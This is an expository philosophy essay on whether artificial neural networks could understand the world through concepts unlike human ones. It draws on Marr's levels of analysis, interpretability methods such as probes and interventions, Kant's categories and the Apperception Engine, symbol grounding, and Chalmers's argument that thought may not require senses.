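# Whether a non-human mind could understand the world in its own way, and whether humans could explain it

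## What could differ between two minds

People's senses supply material, their concepts sort it into kinds such as "dog" or "debt", and their reasoning connects one judgement with the next. Philosophers disagree about whether every possible mind must be organised this way. For a long time their examples were gods, animals and imagined beings from other planets. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, have added a case that people can open up and examine. These programs now do much that people do by understanding, and their makers cannot fully describe how. If such a program reached its conclusions in its own way, could humans explain that way to one another?

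For now, "mind" means any system that takes in information and then draws conclusions or acts. Two minds can differ in at least four ways, and arguments about artificial intelligence often shift from one kind of difference to another.

### Material, route, concepts and experience

The most visible difference is in the physical material that realises a mind or a computation, which philosophers call its *substrate*. A brain is made of living cells, while a computer chip is mostly silicon.

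Two minds can also differ in their *route*, the series of internal steps and representations that leads from input to a conclusion or action. For example, two people may walk to the same house across a city, one by remembering a list of turnings and the other by consulting a mental map. Their brains are made of the same material and they both reach the house, but if a street is closed, only the person with the map can find a way around it.

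Two minds could also differ in their concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. A concept in this sense need not have a natural human description. Human languages already divide things differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English has a single broad word. An English speaker can learn that distinction in a minute. It is a much stronger claim that a mind might have distinctions no human could learn.

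The last possible difference is in conscious experience, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system and, if so, what it is like. A machine might sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones as reliably as a person does without experiencing red, so its skill at sorting is not yet evidence about what it feels. The question is still hard to set aside completely, because some philosophers think that nothing can understand without experience.

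A finding about one of these differences seldom settles another. In an example from Pierucci and colleagues, two networks trained separately could arrive at the same internal distinction, and humans might still have no adequate description of it.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, provided the standard way to distinguish what a mind is made of from how it reaches an answer. He argued that nobody completely understands an information-processing device until they understand it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

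The top level describes the task, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions define addition regardless of which numerals the shop prints on its receipts.

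The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm, or step-by-step method, for working on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Every notation makes some information easy to see and the rest hard to see. Decimal notation, for example, shows clearly whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. If the numbers are in decimal, one algorithm for adding them is to work from right to left and carry.

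The lowest level is the physical realisation, such as gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr said that the child and the cash register may well follow the same algorithm. He also mentioned an unbeatable tic-tac-toe player that two engineers had built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

In these terms, a mind's route belongs to the middle level and its substrate to the bottom one. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, but not independent. An earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer who has fast digital memory will use a serial algorithm for it, while one who has a laser and photographic plates will use an optical one. Brains and chips differ in a similar way. A nerve cell has around ten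 thousand connections, because biological wiring grows easily in three dimensions, whereas the chips of Marr's day had roughly as many connections as switches and worked better one step at a time. The material can therefore make a route easier or harder to carry out, which is some reason to expect brains and chips to work differently, though it doesn't prove that they do.

Two of the four differences, content and experience, fit less neatly into this scheme. For content, Vincent Müller observes in *Philosophy of AI* that a row of switches in the state 1010110 can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey. The physical state and the rules for manipulating it do not determine which it means. For experience, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, divides Marr's bottom level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the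 functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. A computer could conceivably match a brain in one of these respects and lack the others, so "the hardware" is too coarse a term for the debate about AI consciousness.

### Multiplying on paper, in a circuit and on a slide rule

A simple digital circuit multiplies in much the same way as a pupil doing long multiplication, but in binary. To work out 11 × 14 on paper, the pupil multiplies 11 by 4 to get 44, multiplies 11 by 1 and shifts the result one place to the left to get 110, then adds the two to get 154. The circuit holds the same numbers as 1011 and 1110. It multiplies 1011 by each digit of 1110 in turn, shifts each result to its proper place, and adds them. In decimal, it adds 0, 22, 44 and 88, which also makes 154. The circuit needs no times table because it only ever multiplies by 0 or 1, and some circuits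 produce all the partial results at once.

A slide rule reaches the same kind of answer differently. It relies on logarithms. The (base-ten) logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms:

log(x × y) = log x + log y

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths that represent logarithms. On a ten-inch scale, the mark for a number x is 10 × log x inches from the left end, as *Slide Rule ABC’s and D’s* explains, so the mark for 2 is at 3.01 inches and the mark for 3 is at 4.77 inches. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the upper scale until its 1 is above the 2 on the lower scale, then finds the 3 on the upper scale. That 3 is now 3.01 + 4.77 = 7.78 inches from the left end of the lower scale, and the mark beneath it is 6. No step in this process represents a partial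 product.

A slide rule multiplies by adding logarithms, but this method doesn't depend on the wood. A programmer can make a silicon chip multiply the same way, and a person can do it with a pencil and a printed table of logarithms. A difference in material therefore does not by itself imply a difference in method, nor can we conclude that two systems used the same method because they reached the same answer.

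Harder problems often reveal which method a device uses. Asked for 1,234 × 5,678, the circuit returns 7,006,652. The slide rule gives about three significant figures, and the user has to work out the power of ten separately. Testing both devices only on 2 × 3 would not have distinguished them. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks can likewise agree on every input and output while performing radically different computations, one of which may be a brittle shortcut.

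How similar two routes are also depends on the level of detail of the comparison. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier analyses had disagreed about whether such networks all find the same solution. The paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction, and it identifies a single abstract procedure behind circuits that look different in detail.

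### How a neural network gets from input to output

A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. A basic unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, it outputs 4. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −2 and the unit would output 0. A large model has billions of weights.

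An *activation* is the list of numbers the network holds at one point in this process. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds to the list it receives rather than replacing it. As Barez and colleagues write it, the activation after any layer equals the original list for the token plus everything the layers so far have added, apart from some rescaling. Some components carry information from one token's position to another, and others transform the numbers at each position. The program uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares activations to neural activity in the brain, partly because both are hard to read.

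A program sets the weights through *training*, which typically begins with random values. The program feeds in an enormous quantity of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly so that this token would have been more probable. Developers therefore decide how a model learns, but not what it learns. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this leaves people in an odd position with respect to Marr's levels. They know the training objective exactly, because they wrote it, and with access to the model they can look up every weight, but they don't know the procedure the model follows, which is the level in between.

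The objective can still affect a model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in written text. A person counting one letter at a time would not favour round numbers.

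To find the missing procedure, researchers look for representations. A *representation* is a pattern in the activations that tracks something and that the network uses in later computation. Showing that a pattern tracks something takes a different test from showing that the network uses it.

A *probe* tests for tracking. To find out whether a model registers the tense of a sentence, for example, a researcher collects activations from many past-tense and present-tense sentences, trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the activations, and tests it on new sentences. The classifier must be simple because a powerful one might compute the tense itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the restriction to simple functions avoids such trivial results. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. *Open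 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only as a source of hypotheses.

An *intervention* tests whether a model uses an internal state. The researcher changes the state by strengthening a pattern, suppressing it or copying in the activation from another input, then observes the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a unit is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone turns it up or down.

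*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into simpler features and ranks them twice, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depends on them. Changing features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Changing other features affected both, so those features have a better claim to be representations in the full sense. Even a successful intervention shows only that a pattern matters, and the network may contain other patterns that do the same job.

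### Reasons, mechanisms and usable accounts

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. Suppose a bank's neural network turns down a loan application. One explanation gives the reasons for the conclusion: the applicant's repayments already take up half their income, and people in that position often default. Another gives the mechanism, meaning which activations tracked which facts and how they pushed the output towards refusal. A third helps the applicant act, for example by paying off the car loan and applying again in six months.

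A good justification for a decision may not describe how the decision was made. The bank could give sound reasons for its decision even though the network relied on the applicant's postcode, and those reasons would then be a false account of what produced the decision. A complete list of the network's multiplications would be accurate but of no use to the applicant. Similarly, in Marr's cash register example, the shoppers' expectations explain why the total is right, and the wiring explains how the register produced it.

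*Interpretability* is research into how a network's internal states produce its behaviour. *Explainability* is the degree to which people can get an account of a system's behaviour that they can understand and use. Success at interpretability does not guarantee explainability, or even control. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still be unable to steer the behaviour reliably.

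### The main positions

Some of the positions below are compatible because they concern different ways minds could differ. For example, someone who thinks a mind's material is irrelevant can believe either that minds converge or that they diverge.

- Understanding must have the human form: any mind with knowledge of objects has to receive material from outside itself and bring it under general concepts, a view that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant.
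- The material is irrelevant: what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, as functionalists hold, so the right organisation would produce a mind in silicon as well as in neurons.
- Only living matter will do: some or all mental properties depend on features of living things, a view that goes by the name of biological naturalism.
- Different minds converge: systems that learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, whatever they consist of.
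- Different minds diverge beyond translation: a system may rely on distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which Pierucci and colleagues call xeno-representations.

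## Kant on senses, understanding and reason

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, heavily revised in 1787) gives the strongest defence of the view that every understanding must have the human form. Kant asked what any mind must do to know an object at all, rather than arguing from facts about human brains. He thought the answer revealed much about how such a mind must work. If he was right, a machine that knows things about the world is organised partly like a human mind, even if it differs in other ways.

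### Three capacities

Kant distinguished three capacities of the mind. *Sensibility* is the capacity to be affected by objects and so to have what Kant called intuitions, which are representations of single things, such as this warmth or that patch of grey. *Understanding* is the capacity to judge. It brings intuitions under general concepts, such as "warm", which can apply to a stone, a bath or a hand. *Reason* draws inferences from judgments, looks for a more general judgment from which several of them follow, and then looks for the grounds of that judgment.

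According to Kant, knowledge of objects needs both the senses and the understanding. He wrote, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." The first half is easy to accept, since nobody can learn whether unicorns exist by inspecting the concept of a unicorn. The second half is less obvious, because it isn't clear why a mind couldn't know the world just by taking in what its senses deliver.

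Kant argued that impressions arrive one after another, but that their order alone does not establish an order in the world. Someone standing close to a house sees the roof, then a window, then the door. Someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it by the mill, then by the bridge. Both people have a series of impressions, but only the second saw something happen. Nothing in the impressions marks this difference. The observer makes it by judging that the ship's positions had to come in that order, whereas one could just as well have looked at the house from the door upwards. This necessity expresses a rule, and for Kant, rules belong to the understanding. Richard Evans, a computer scientist, gives a modern version of the problem in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A robot's camera may record a yellow pixel to the left of a red one, but the recording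 does not show which of the two things is nearer.

The combining also has to happen within one consciousness. If one person sees the sun and another feels the stone, neither can yet judge that the sun warms the stone. Kant called this requirement the *unity of apperception*.

Unlike the senses and the understanding, reason supplies no objects. It leads us to seek a complete and unified explanation, which keeps inquiry going. But Kant held that we never encounter the completed whole, and he blamed much bad metaphysics on people who thought they had.

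### A stone warming in the sun

Kant thought that judgments come in a fixed set of forms, three under each of four headings. The stone can illustrate all twelve.

| Heading | Forms of judgment |
|---|---|
| Quantity | All stones are warm. Some stones are warm. This stone is warm. |
| Quality | The stone is warm. The stone is not warm. The stone is non-warm. |
| Relation | The stone is warm. If the sun shines, the stone gets warm. The stone is either warm or cold. |
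| Modality | The stone may be warm. The stone is warm. The stone must be warm. |

Each form corresponds to a *category*, a basic concept that we do not get from experience because we need it to have experience at all. The form "the stone is warm" corresponds to the category of a lasting thing that has properties, and the "if" form corresponds to the category of cause and effect.

Suppose someone touches a stone early on a clear morning and finds it cold, then finds it warm an hour later. Sensibility supplies the brightness, the grey, the cold and then the warmth, all in space and time. The understanding treats the grey, the cold and the warmth as properties of a single stone that has lasted through the hour. The person can now say that when the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm. In his *Prolegomena* of 1783, where the example comes from, Kant thought that this sentence reports only how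 one observer's perceptions have gone together. "The sun warms the stone" adds that the sun causes the warmth, so that anybody in the same place would find the same thing. No sensation corresponds to this added concept of cause. Through reason, the person then connects this judgment with others about hot roofs and melting snow, and looks for a law of heat that covers them all and for an explanation of that law.

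The case for a definite structure is strong because it starts from the task. It belongs to the top level of Marr's scheme, which describes what a system has to achieve and why, so it should hold for silicon as much as for neurons. However, it applies only to minds that know *objects*, not to systems that merely respond well to their inputs. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the two differ in ability or only in what we choose to call knowledge.

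### Other senses, and an intellect without any

Kant held that space and time are the forms of human sensibility, and that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings share them. Gomes, Moore and Stephenson warn in *On the Necessity of the Categories* that he is often misread as saying that minds with non-spatial senses are possible. He thought that the idea of such a mind contains no contradiction, but that this doesn't show such a mind could really exist, and that we cannot know whether it could.

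Kant also described a stranger case, an *intuitive* intellect. Human understanding is *discursive*, meaning that it has to apply general concepts to material that comes from elsewhere. An intuitive intellect would not need such material. Kant's example was a divine understanding that would produce objects by representing them. With no outside material to sort, it would have no use for the categories. Kant raised this only as a possibility, to mark the limit of his argument, and did not claim that such an intellect exists.

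No artificial system is a plausible candidate for what Kant calls an intuitive understanding, which would create its objects by thinking of them. A neural network works on data it did not create in this way, though whether a stream of text can do the job of the senses is a separate question. The relevant issue for machines is therefore how much two discursive minds could differ.

### Could a discursive mind have other categories?

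Gomes and colleagues distinguish three views Kant could have held about a mind that receives material and sorts it under general concepts, as ours does, but has some other basic concept, or category, where we have "cause". He could have held that we can know such a mind is possible, that we can know it is impossible, or that we can know neither. They soon drop the first view because, if we cannot know that beings with other senses are possible, it would be odd if we could know that beings with other categories are.

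We cannot decide between the remaining two from Kant's texts. In one passage he says that we can give no further ground for having precisely these categories, just as we can give none for having space and time. This sounds like an admission of ignorance, but he may have meant that there is no further ground for why *every* discursive mind has them. In another passage he says that the categories extend to objects of any sensible intuition, whether or not it resembles ours. As Gomes and colleagues point out, it follows only that we could think about all those objects with our categories, not that every discursive mind must have them. Another creature might think about the same objects with different categories.

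Both positions also face philosophical problems. Anyone who says that other categories are impossible has to explain how we could know this. If it follows from the definition of a discursive mind alone, they have to derive all twelve categories from that definition, which looks hardest for the forms of judgment that Kant added to traditional logic. If it is a substantive truth, they can't use Kant's usual explanation of such knowledge, because it relies on space and time, which may be peculiar to humans.

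Those who say we can't know whether other discursive minds share our categories still agree that every such mind must have the unity of apperception. They therefore have to explain why reflection on our own minds can establish the one but not the other. One possible answer draws on the Kant scholar Béatrice Longuenesse, who holds that the categories depend partly on space and time because they are rules for combining spatial and temporal material. Uncertainty about other beings' senses would then extend to their categories. It would not obviously extend to their forms of judgment, though, and Kant insisted that the forms of judgment and the categories are at bottom the same functions.

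Gomes and colleagues argue that Kant could not claim to *know* that the choice between impossibility and ignorance is beyond settling. Kant regarded philosophy as a kind of self-knowledge in which nothing has to stay hidden, so he should accept that whenever we can know a philosophical truth, we can also know that we can. Suppose he knew that the choice could not be settled. If we could know that other categories are impossible, we could find out that we can know it, and that would settle the choice. He would therefore have to conclude that we cannot know it, and that ignorance is the right answer. But this conclusion also settles the choice, which contradicts what he supposedly knew. He can only suspect that the choice cannot be settled, or say nothing. Gomes and colleagues think that Kant can stay neutral in this way, and that his silence on the point may reflect it.

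I would not read too much about machines into a dispute over what one eighteenth-century philosopher was entitled to assert.

The dispute still leaves a minimal version of Kant's claim well supported, namely that a mind that gets its material from outside and knows objects has to combine that material under general rules in one consciousness. Kant also claims that it must do so using the concepts of lasting things, causes and the rest of his list. This stronger claim would make an artificial mind familiar to us, but even sympathetic readers cannot find a decisive argument for it. A machine could therefore meet the general requirement and still rely on basic concepts unlike ours. This leaves open whether people could translate those concepts.

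### A program built to Kant's specification

Evans tried to turn Kant's account into working software. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, describe the result, the Apperception Engine, which takes a series of sensor readings and searches for a theory that makes sense of them. A theory consists of some objects, a starting state, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. It has to reproduce the readings, and it also has to meet four conditions of unity:

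- Spatial unity: a chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- Conceptual unity: every concept appears in some constraint, as when "on" excludes "off".
- Static unity: everything that is true at one moment satisfies the constraints.
- Temporal unity: causal rules connect each moment with the next.

Among the theories that pass, the program looks for the smallest.

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two sensors switch between on and off over ten moments, with several readings missing. It describes three theories that fit the data. In the first, each sensor cycles through three internal states, two of them "on" and one "off". In the second, the sensors sit in a ring with a third, unseen object, and each takes on the state its left-hand neighbour had a moment before. In the third, the sensors move along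 a row of fixed black and white cells and switch on over the black ones. All three theories satisfy the unity conditions and fill in the missing readings. Their sizes are 16, 12 and 17, and the program selects the smallest, which is the one with the unseen object. A system can therefore have Kant's structure and still allow quite different accounts of the same data.

The tests covered five kinds of task. A task counted as solved only if the program predicted every hidden reading correctly.

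| Task | Number | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 249 |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 22 |
| Continuing a sequence of letters | 30 | 23 |
| Combining information from different senses | 20 | 17 |
| Objects that pass out of sight behind others | 20 | 18 |

The inputs were tiny, under 300 bits each, and the program had up to four hours for each task. It started each letter sequence without practice on earlier ones, although its makers told it the order of the alphabet. They rate its performance on these puzzles as human-level. When it failed on the tunes and rhythms, it had run out of time or memory before finding any unified theory. With the rows of cells, it always found a unified theory, but seven times the theory was wrong.

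People can read what the program produces. One letter puzzle runs b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, and the five b's in a row tend to hide the pattern. The program posited three unseen objects that the sensor visits in turn. Two always hold the letter b, and the third starts at a and advances one letter after each visit. In a test with eleven cells, nobody told the program which cells were neighbours. It worked out an arrangement and two rules. A cell that is off turns on if the cell to its right is on, and a cell that is on turns off if both its neighbours are on.

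In his chapter for Kim and Schönecker, Evans describes an experiment that comes closer to the problem of the house and the ship. Two light sensors produced fifty noisy readings, which the program received as a single ordered list with nothing to show which ones belonged to the same moment. It had to assign each reading after the first either to the same moment as the one before or to the next moment, which gives 2⁴⁹ possible histories, more than 500 trillion. The program grouped the readings into moments, sorted the shades of grey into two kinds, added a third sensor that was not in the input, and found two rules for how the kinds change. Putting every shade into one kind would have required no rules, because nothing would ever have changed, but the program favours finer distinctions and so rejected that theory. Evans takes this as support for Kant's remark about blindness, since a mind needs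 a richer theory of how things behave in order to see more differences between them.

Evans acknowledges that the engine falls short of Kant's account of the mind in several ways. It gets all its input at once, whereas Kant's mind makes sense of things as they come. It is given sensors as lasting objects, though Kant thought that a mind has to achieve this. The only spatial relation it represents is containment. Its logic lacks several of Kant's twelve forms of judgement, including "not", "some" and "must", and it has no awareness of its own activity. The four faculties that Evans takes from Kant also do not include reason, unless one counts the preference for small theories. In the same volume, Sorin Baiasu rejects the stronger claim that programs of this sort are themselves cognitive agents.

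Even so, the engine shows that someone can build a good part of Kant's structure and that it is useful. It does not show that understanding needs this structure. Accuracy fell each time Evans and colleagues switched off one of the unity conditions, but that is evidence only about this program, just as a petrol engine's need for spark plugs does not show that a diesel engine needs them. A test of necessity would need a system that nobody built to Kant's plan. Today's language models are the obvious candidates, and the results from the weaker neural networks that the engine beat in 2020 are little evidence about them. If language models turn out to have formed lasting objects and causal rules through training, Kant's case gains support. If they predict well without these, a Kantian can still reply that they do not know objects. Evans leaves room for this reply by treating prediction as only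 a sign of having made sense of something. But the reply turns a claim about what minds can do into a claim about which of them deserve the word "understanding".

Neural networks have some structure before they learn anything. In *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) points out that a model's architecture, its way of splitting text and its training objective determine in advance what counts as data and which relations the model can compute. Lee finds this view more Kantian than one in which a network passively records associations. It supports the general idea that learning requires some prior form, but engineers chose this form and can change it, and it is not a list of categories.

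Lee was replying to *Kant Machine* (2026), a book by the philosopher Yuk Hui that asks whether machines can know, judge and act morally. They disagree largely about recursion, in which a process feeds its results back into itself. Lee argues that Hui moves too easily from feedback to learning and from learning to reflection. Kant's reflective judgment starts with a particular case and searches for a general concept that it does not yet have. Lee objects that a system which keeps correcting itself against a fixed standard does not test whether the standard is right. Lee and Hui may be closer than this suggests, since Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports Hui's view that a machine always follows rules that someone else imposed. That point may be decisive for moral freedom, but it is less so for understanding, because the Apperception Engine found concepts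 and objects that nobody had given it, even though its makers had fixed what would count as a good theory.

### One output, several judgments

*Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective* (Seo, 2024) argues that people cannot help reading an ordinary neural network's outputs as judgments, even if nobody built Kant's forms into it. It also argues that the output never indicates which form of judgment to read into it.

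A classifier might output 1 if a picture contains a human face and 0 if it does not. Under quantity, the 1 could mean that this picture has a face or that all pictures of this type do. Under quality, the 0 could mean "this picture does not have a human face" or "this picture has a non-human face". For relation, Seo uses a network that sorts pictures into cars, dogs and cats. The answer "dog" might be a plain statement, or it might apply a rule that certain features indicate a dog. The network might also have reached "dog" by excluding cars and cats, in which case it could be right every time without having any concept of a dog.

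Seo's point about modality concerns *softmax*, the function that usually forms a classifier's last step. It turns the network's raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Softmax converts scores of 1.00 for "dog" and 1.53 for "cat" into probabilities of 37 and 63 per cent, which people read as "it may be a cat". Seo objects that every judgment comes out this way, including those that should be statements of fact or necessity. A network can learn the logical operation "exactly one of these two inputs is true", whose answer follows necessarily, but softmax still presents that answer as a probability. Seo concludes that the forms of judgment overlap in the output. If machine judgments also have features that human judgments lack, explanations in human terms may only ever approximate them.

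Much of this ambiguity, however, lies in the label. If a person had to press one button for a face and another for no face, the button press would fit all of Seo's readings, but nobody would infer that the person's judgment has no definite form or exceeds human comprehension. We would ask the person or try other pictures. Researchers can try other pictures with a network too. If it outputs "dog" only because it has excluded cars and cats, it should also output "dog" when given a picture of a teapot. Researchers can also suppress the network's internal patterns for cars and cats and see whether the output changes. Such tests can at least partly determine which of the three relations holds.

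Such tests may not remove all of the ambiguity. A small classifier may contain nothing that corresponds to the difference between "not a human face" and "a non-human face". If so, a person who said that the network lacks this distinction would be describing it fully and accurately. This counts against the assumption that everything that sorts things must judge in one of Kant's forms, but it does not show that humans cannot understand how the network sorts.

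Softmax is also a weaker filter than Seo suggests. It shows how the scores compare, but anyone who can inspect the network can still see the scores themselves. Seo grants that a judgment of possibility need not involve a probability, as in "we can draw a circle". So a figure of 63 per cent turns an assertion into a "may be" only if the people who use the figure read it that way.

Most of the original problem disappears with systems that answer in sentences. An image captioner can write "there is no human face in this picture", which has a subject, a predicate and a negation. In a language model, softmax assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, not to the whole claim. If a model gives "must" a probability of 60 per cent in "water must boil at 100 degrees" and picks that word, the sentence still expresses necessity.

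Seo acknowledges that such systems put subjects and predicates into words, but raises a different, stronger worry that fluent use of a word does not prove that a system has the corresponding concept. Following Kant, Seo argues that no definition is ever complete, so there is no final list of functions to check a system against. A language model can easily talk about "I", but part of having a self may be telling one's own movement from the movement of other things, which goes beyond language. To illustrate, Seo trained a network on video from a moving camera to judge whether a ball was moving faster or slower than average, a task that depends on separating the two kinds of movement. The example does not show that language models lack this ability. It does show that we can tell from a well-formed sentence which judgment a system has expressed, but not whether an internal state of that form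 produced the answer. A caption may say "no face" because the network detected the absence of a face, or because captions of similar pictures usually said so, and only tests of the network itself can distinguish the two.

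## Whether thinking requires senses or a body

A language model trained only on text gets its material from outside, as Kant required, but it has never seen, heard or touched anything. If thinking requires senses, no such model thinks, however well it writes. If thinking doesn't require them, a mind could come to understand some things in a way that no human has.

### Why words might not be enough

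Empiricist philosophers hold that our ideas come from experience. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that every simple idea derives from an impression. He thought that nobody could have an idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, applied this question to computers. Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters you don't understand. If you already speak another language, you might still work out the meanings, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because you know what people tend to write about. If you were learning Chinese as your first language, you would have nothing to go on. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols purely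 by their shapes is in the same position as the first-language learner, and that its symbols, like the words in a book, mean something only to the people who read them.

Harnad's remedy was to build meaning up from the senses. A system first needs internal copies of what reaches its sense organs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. With these it can tell two horses apart, but it can't tell that both are horses. For that it needs detectors that keep only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to the detector, and names can then be combined, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone what a zebra is. Harnad therefore gives language a large role, as long as some of its words connect with the senses. In *Language writ large*, he still holds that language models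 completely lack this connection.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages, but never observes the world the messages are about. They argued that the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean, because meaning depends on what speakers intend and on the world outside language. They also predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If such a system passed every test, that would refute the prediction but not the argument, because anyone who thinks that meaning is a connection with the world could accept that its answers were right and still deny that it understood.

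Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn part of the worry into a theorem. They ask how often a listener who has only the words can recover what a speaker meant. M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

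The left side is how uncertain you are about the meaning after hearing the words. The first term on the right is how uncertain you would still be if you also knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Suppose every remark in a language left the same four meanings equally likely, but anyone present would know which one the speaker meant. The left side is then 2 bits, all of it in the last term. By the theorem, someone who has only the words can identify the right meaning at most 25 per cent of the time, however much they read.

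Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorem on a game in which a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one of them, for instance as "darkish red". A decoder then tried to recover the colour from a model's activations. For one margin of error, the theorem limited the decoder's success rate to 70 per cent. The results for all six models fell below that limit, including three models that had learned from pictures as well as text. The vision models had no advantage in principle, because they never saw the chips. A sighted person who read the description without seeing the chips would face the same limit. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn from a remark without its context, and does not establish whether a mind without senses can think.

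A more radical tradition objects to treating the mind as a receiver of information. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes embodied cognition as research that treats the body, the environment and the situation as critical to cognition. Enactive theories add that cognition involves action. The strongest version holds that understanding is skilled dealing with a world, so understanding a bicycle is mainly being able to ride one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger, criticised AI along these lines in 1972. He thought that people handle everyday situations through practical know-how, and that a disembodied program lacks it.

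Brain research gives this view some support. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites studies in which words for actions engaged the brain areas that control movement. But this activity may accompany the words without constituting an understanding of them, and findings about human brains cannot establish how every possible mind must work.

### Chalmers's pure thinker

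In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a mind could think without ever having sensed anything. He argues against the *sense-thought thesis*, his name for the claim that any possible being that thinks must have been able to sense at that time or earlier. The thesis allows for a person who loses every sense and goes on thinking. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas accepted it only for humans, since they believed that angels think without senses.

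A *pure thinker* is a being that can think but has never been able to sense, or even to form mental images. Chalmers counts any input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation as sensing, and a pure thinker has none of these. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something similar, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna thought this man would know that he existed. But the floating man has eyes and skin, even if he isn't using them. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could touch, taste and smell.

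The argument that thinking doesn't require senses or a body rests on what we can conceive. We can imagine a computer with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and this description contains no obvious contradiction. Chalmers's principle is that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. Before modern chemistry, for example, people could conceive of water without hydrogen, but the discovery that water is H₂O defeated the inference that such water is possible.

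A similar discovery could invalidate the inference about thinking. Scientists might find that all human thinking depends on some underlying process that requires senses, and conclude that thinking is that process. The imagined computer would then be doing what Chalmers calls *schminking*, which meets every condition in our concept of thinking but lacks the underlying process.

He doubts that our concept of thinking is so centred on humans. In his view, Martians who judge and reason are thinking, however different their internal processes are from ours, and whatever schminks also thinks. He adds that little would change if he were wrong about the word "think", because machines that schmink would be on a par with humans who think. This second reply also works against a Kantian who reserves the word "understanding" for minds organised like ours.

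Chalmers then examines several theories of what the hidden process might be. Each has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them, and only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

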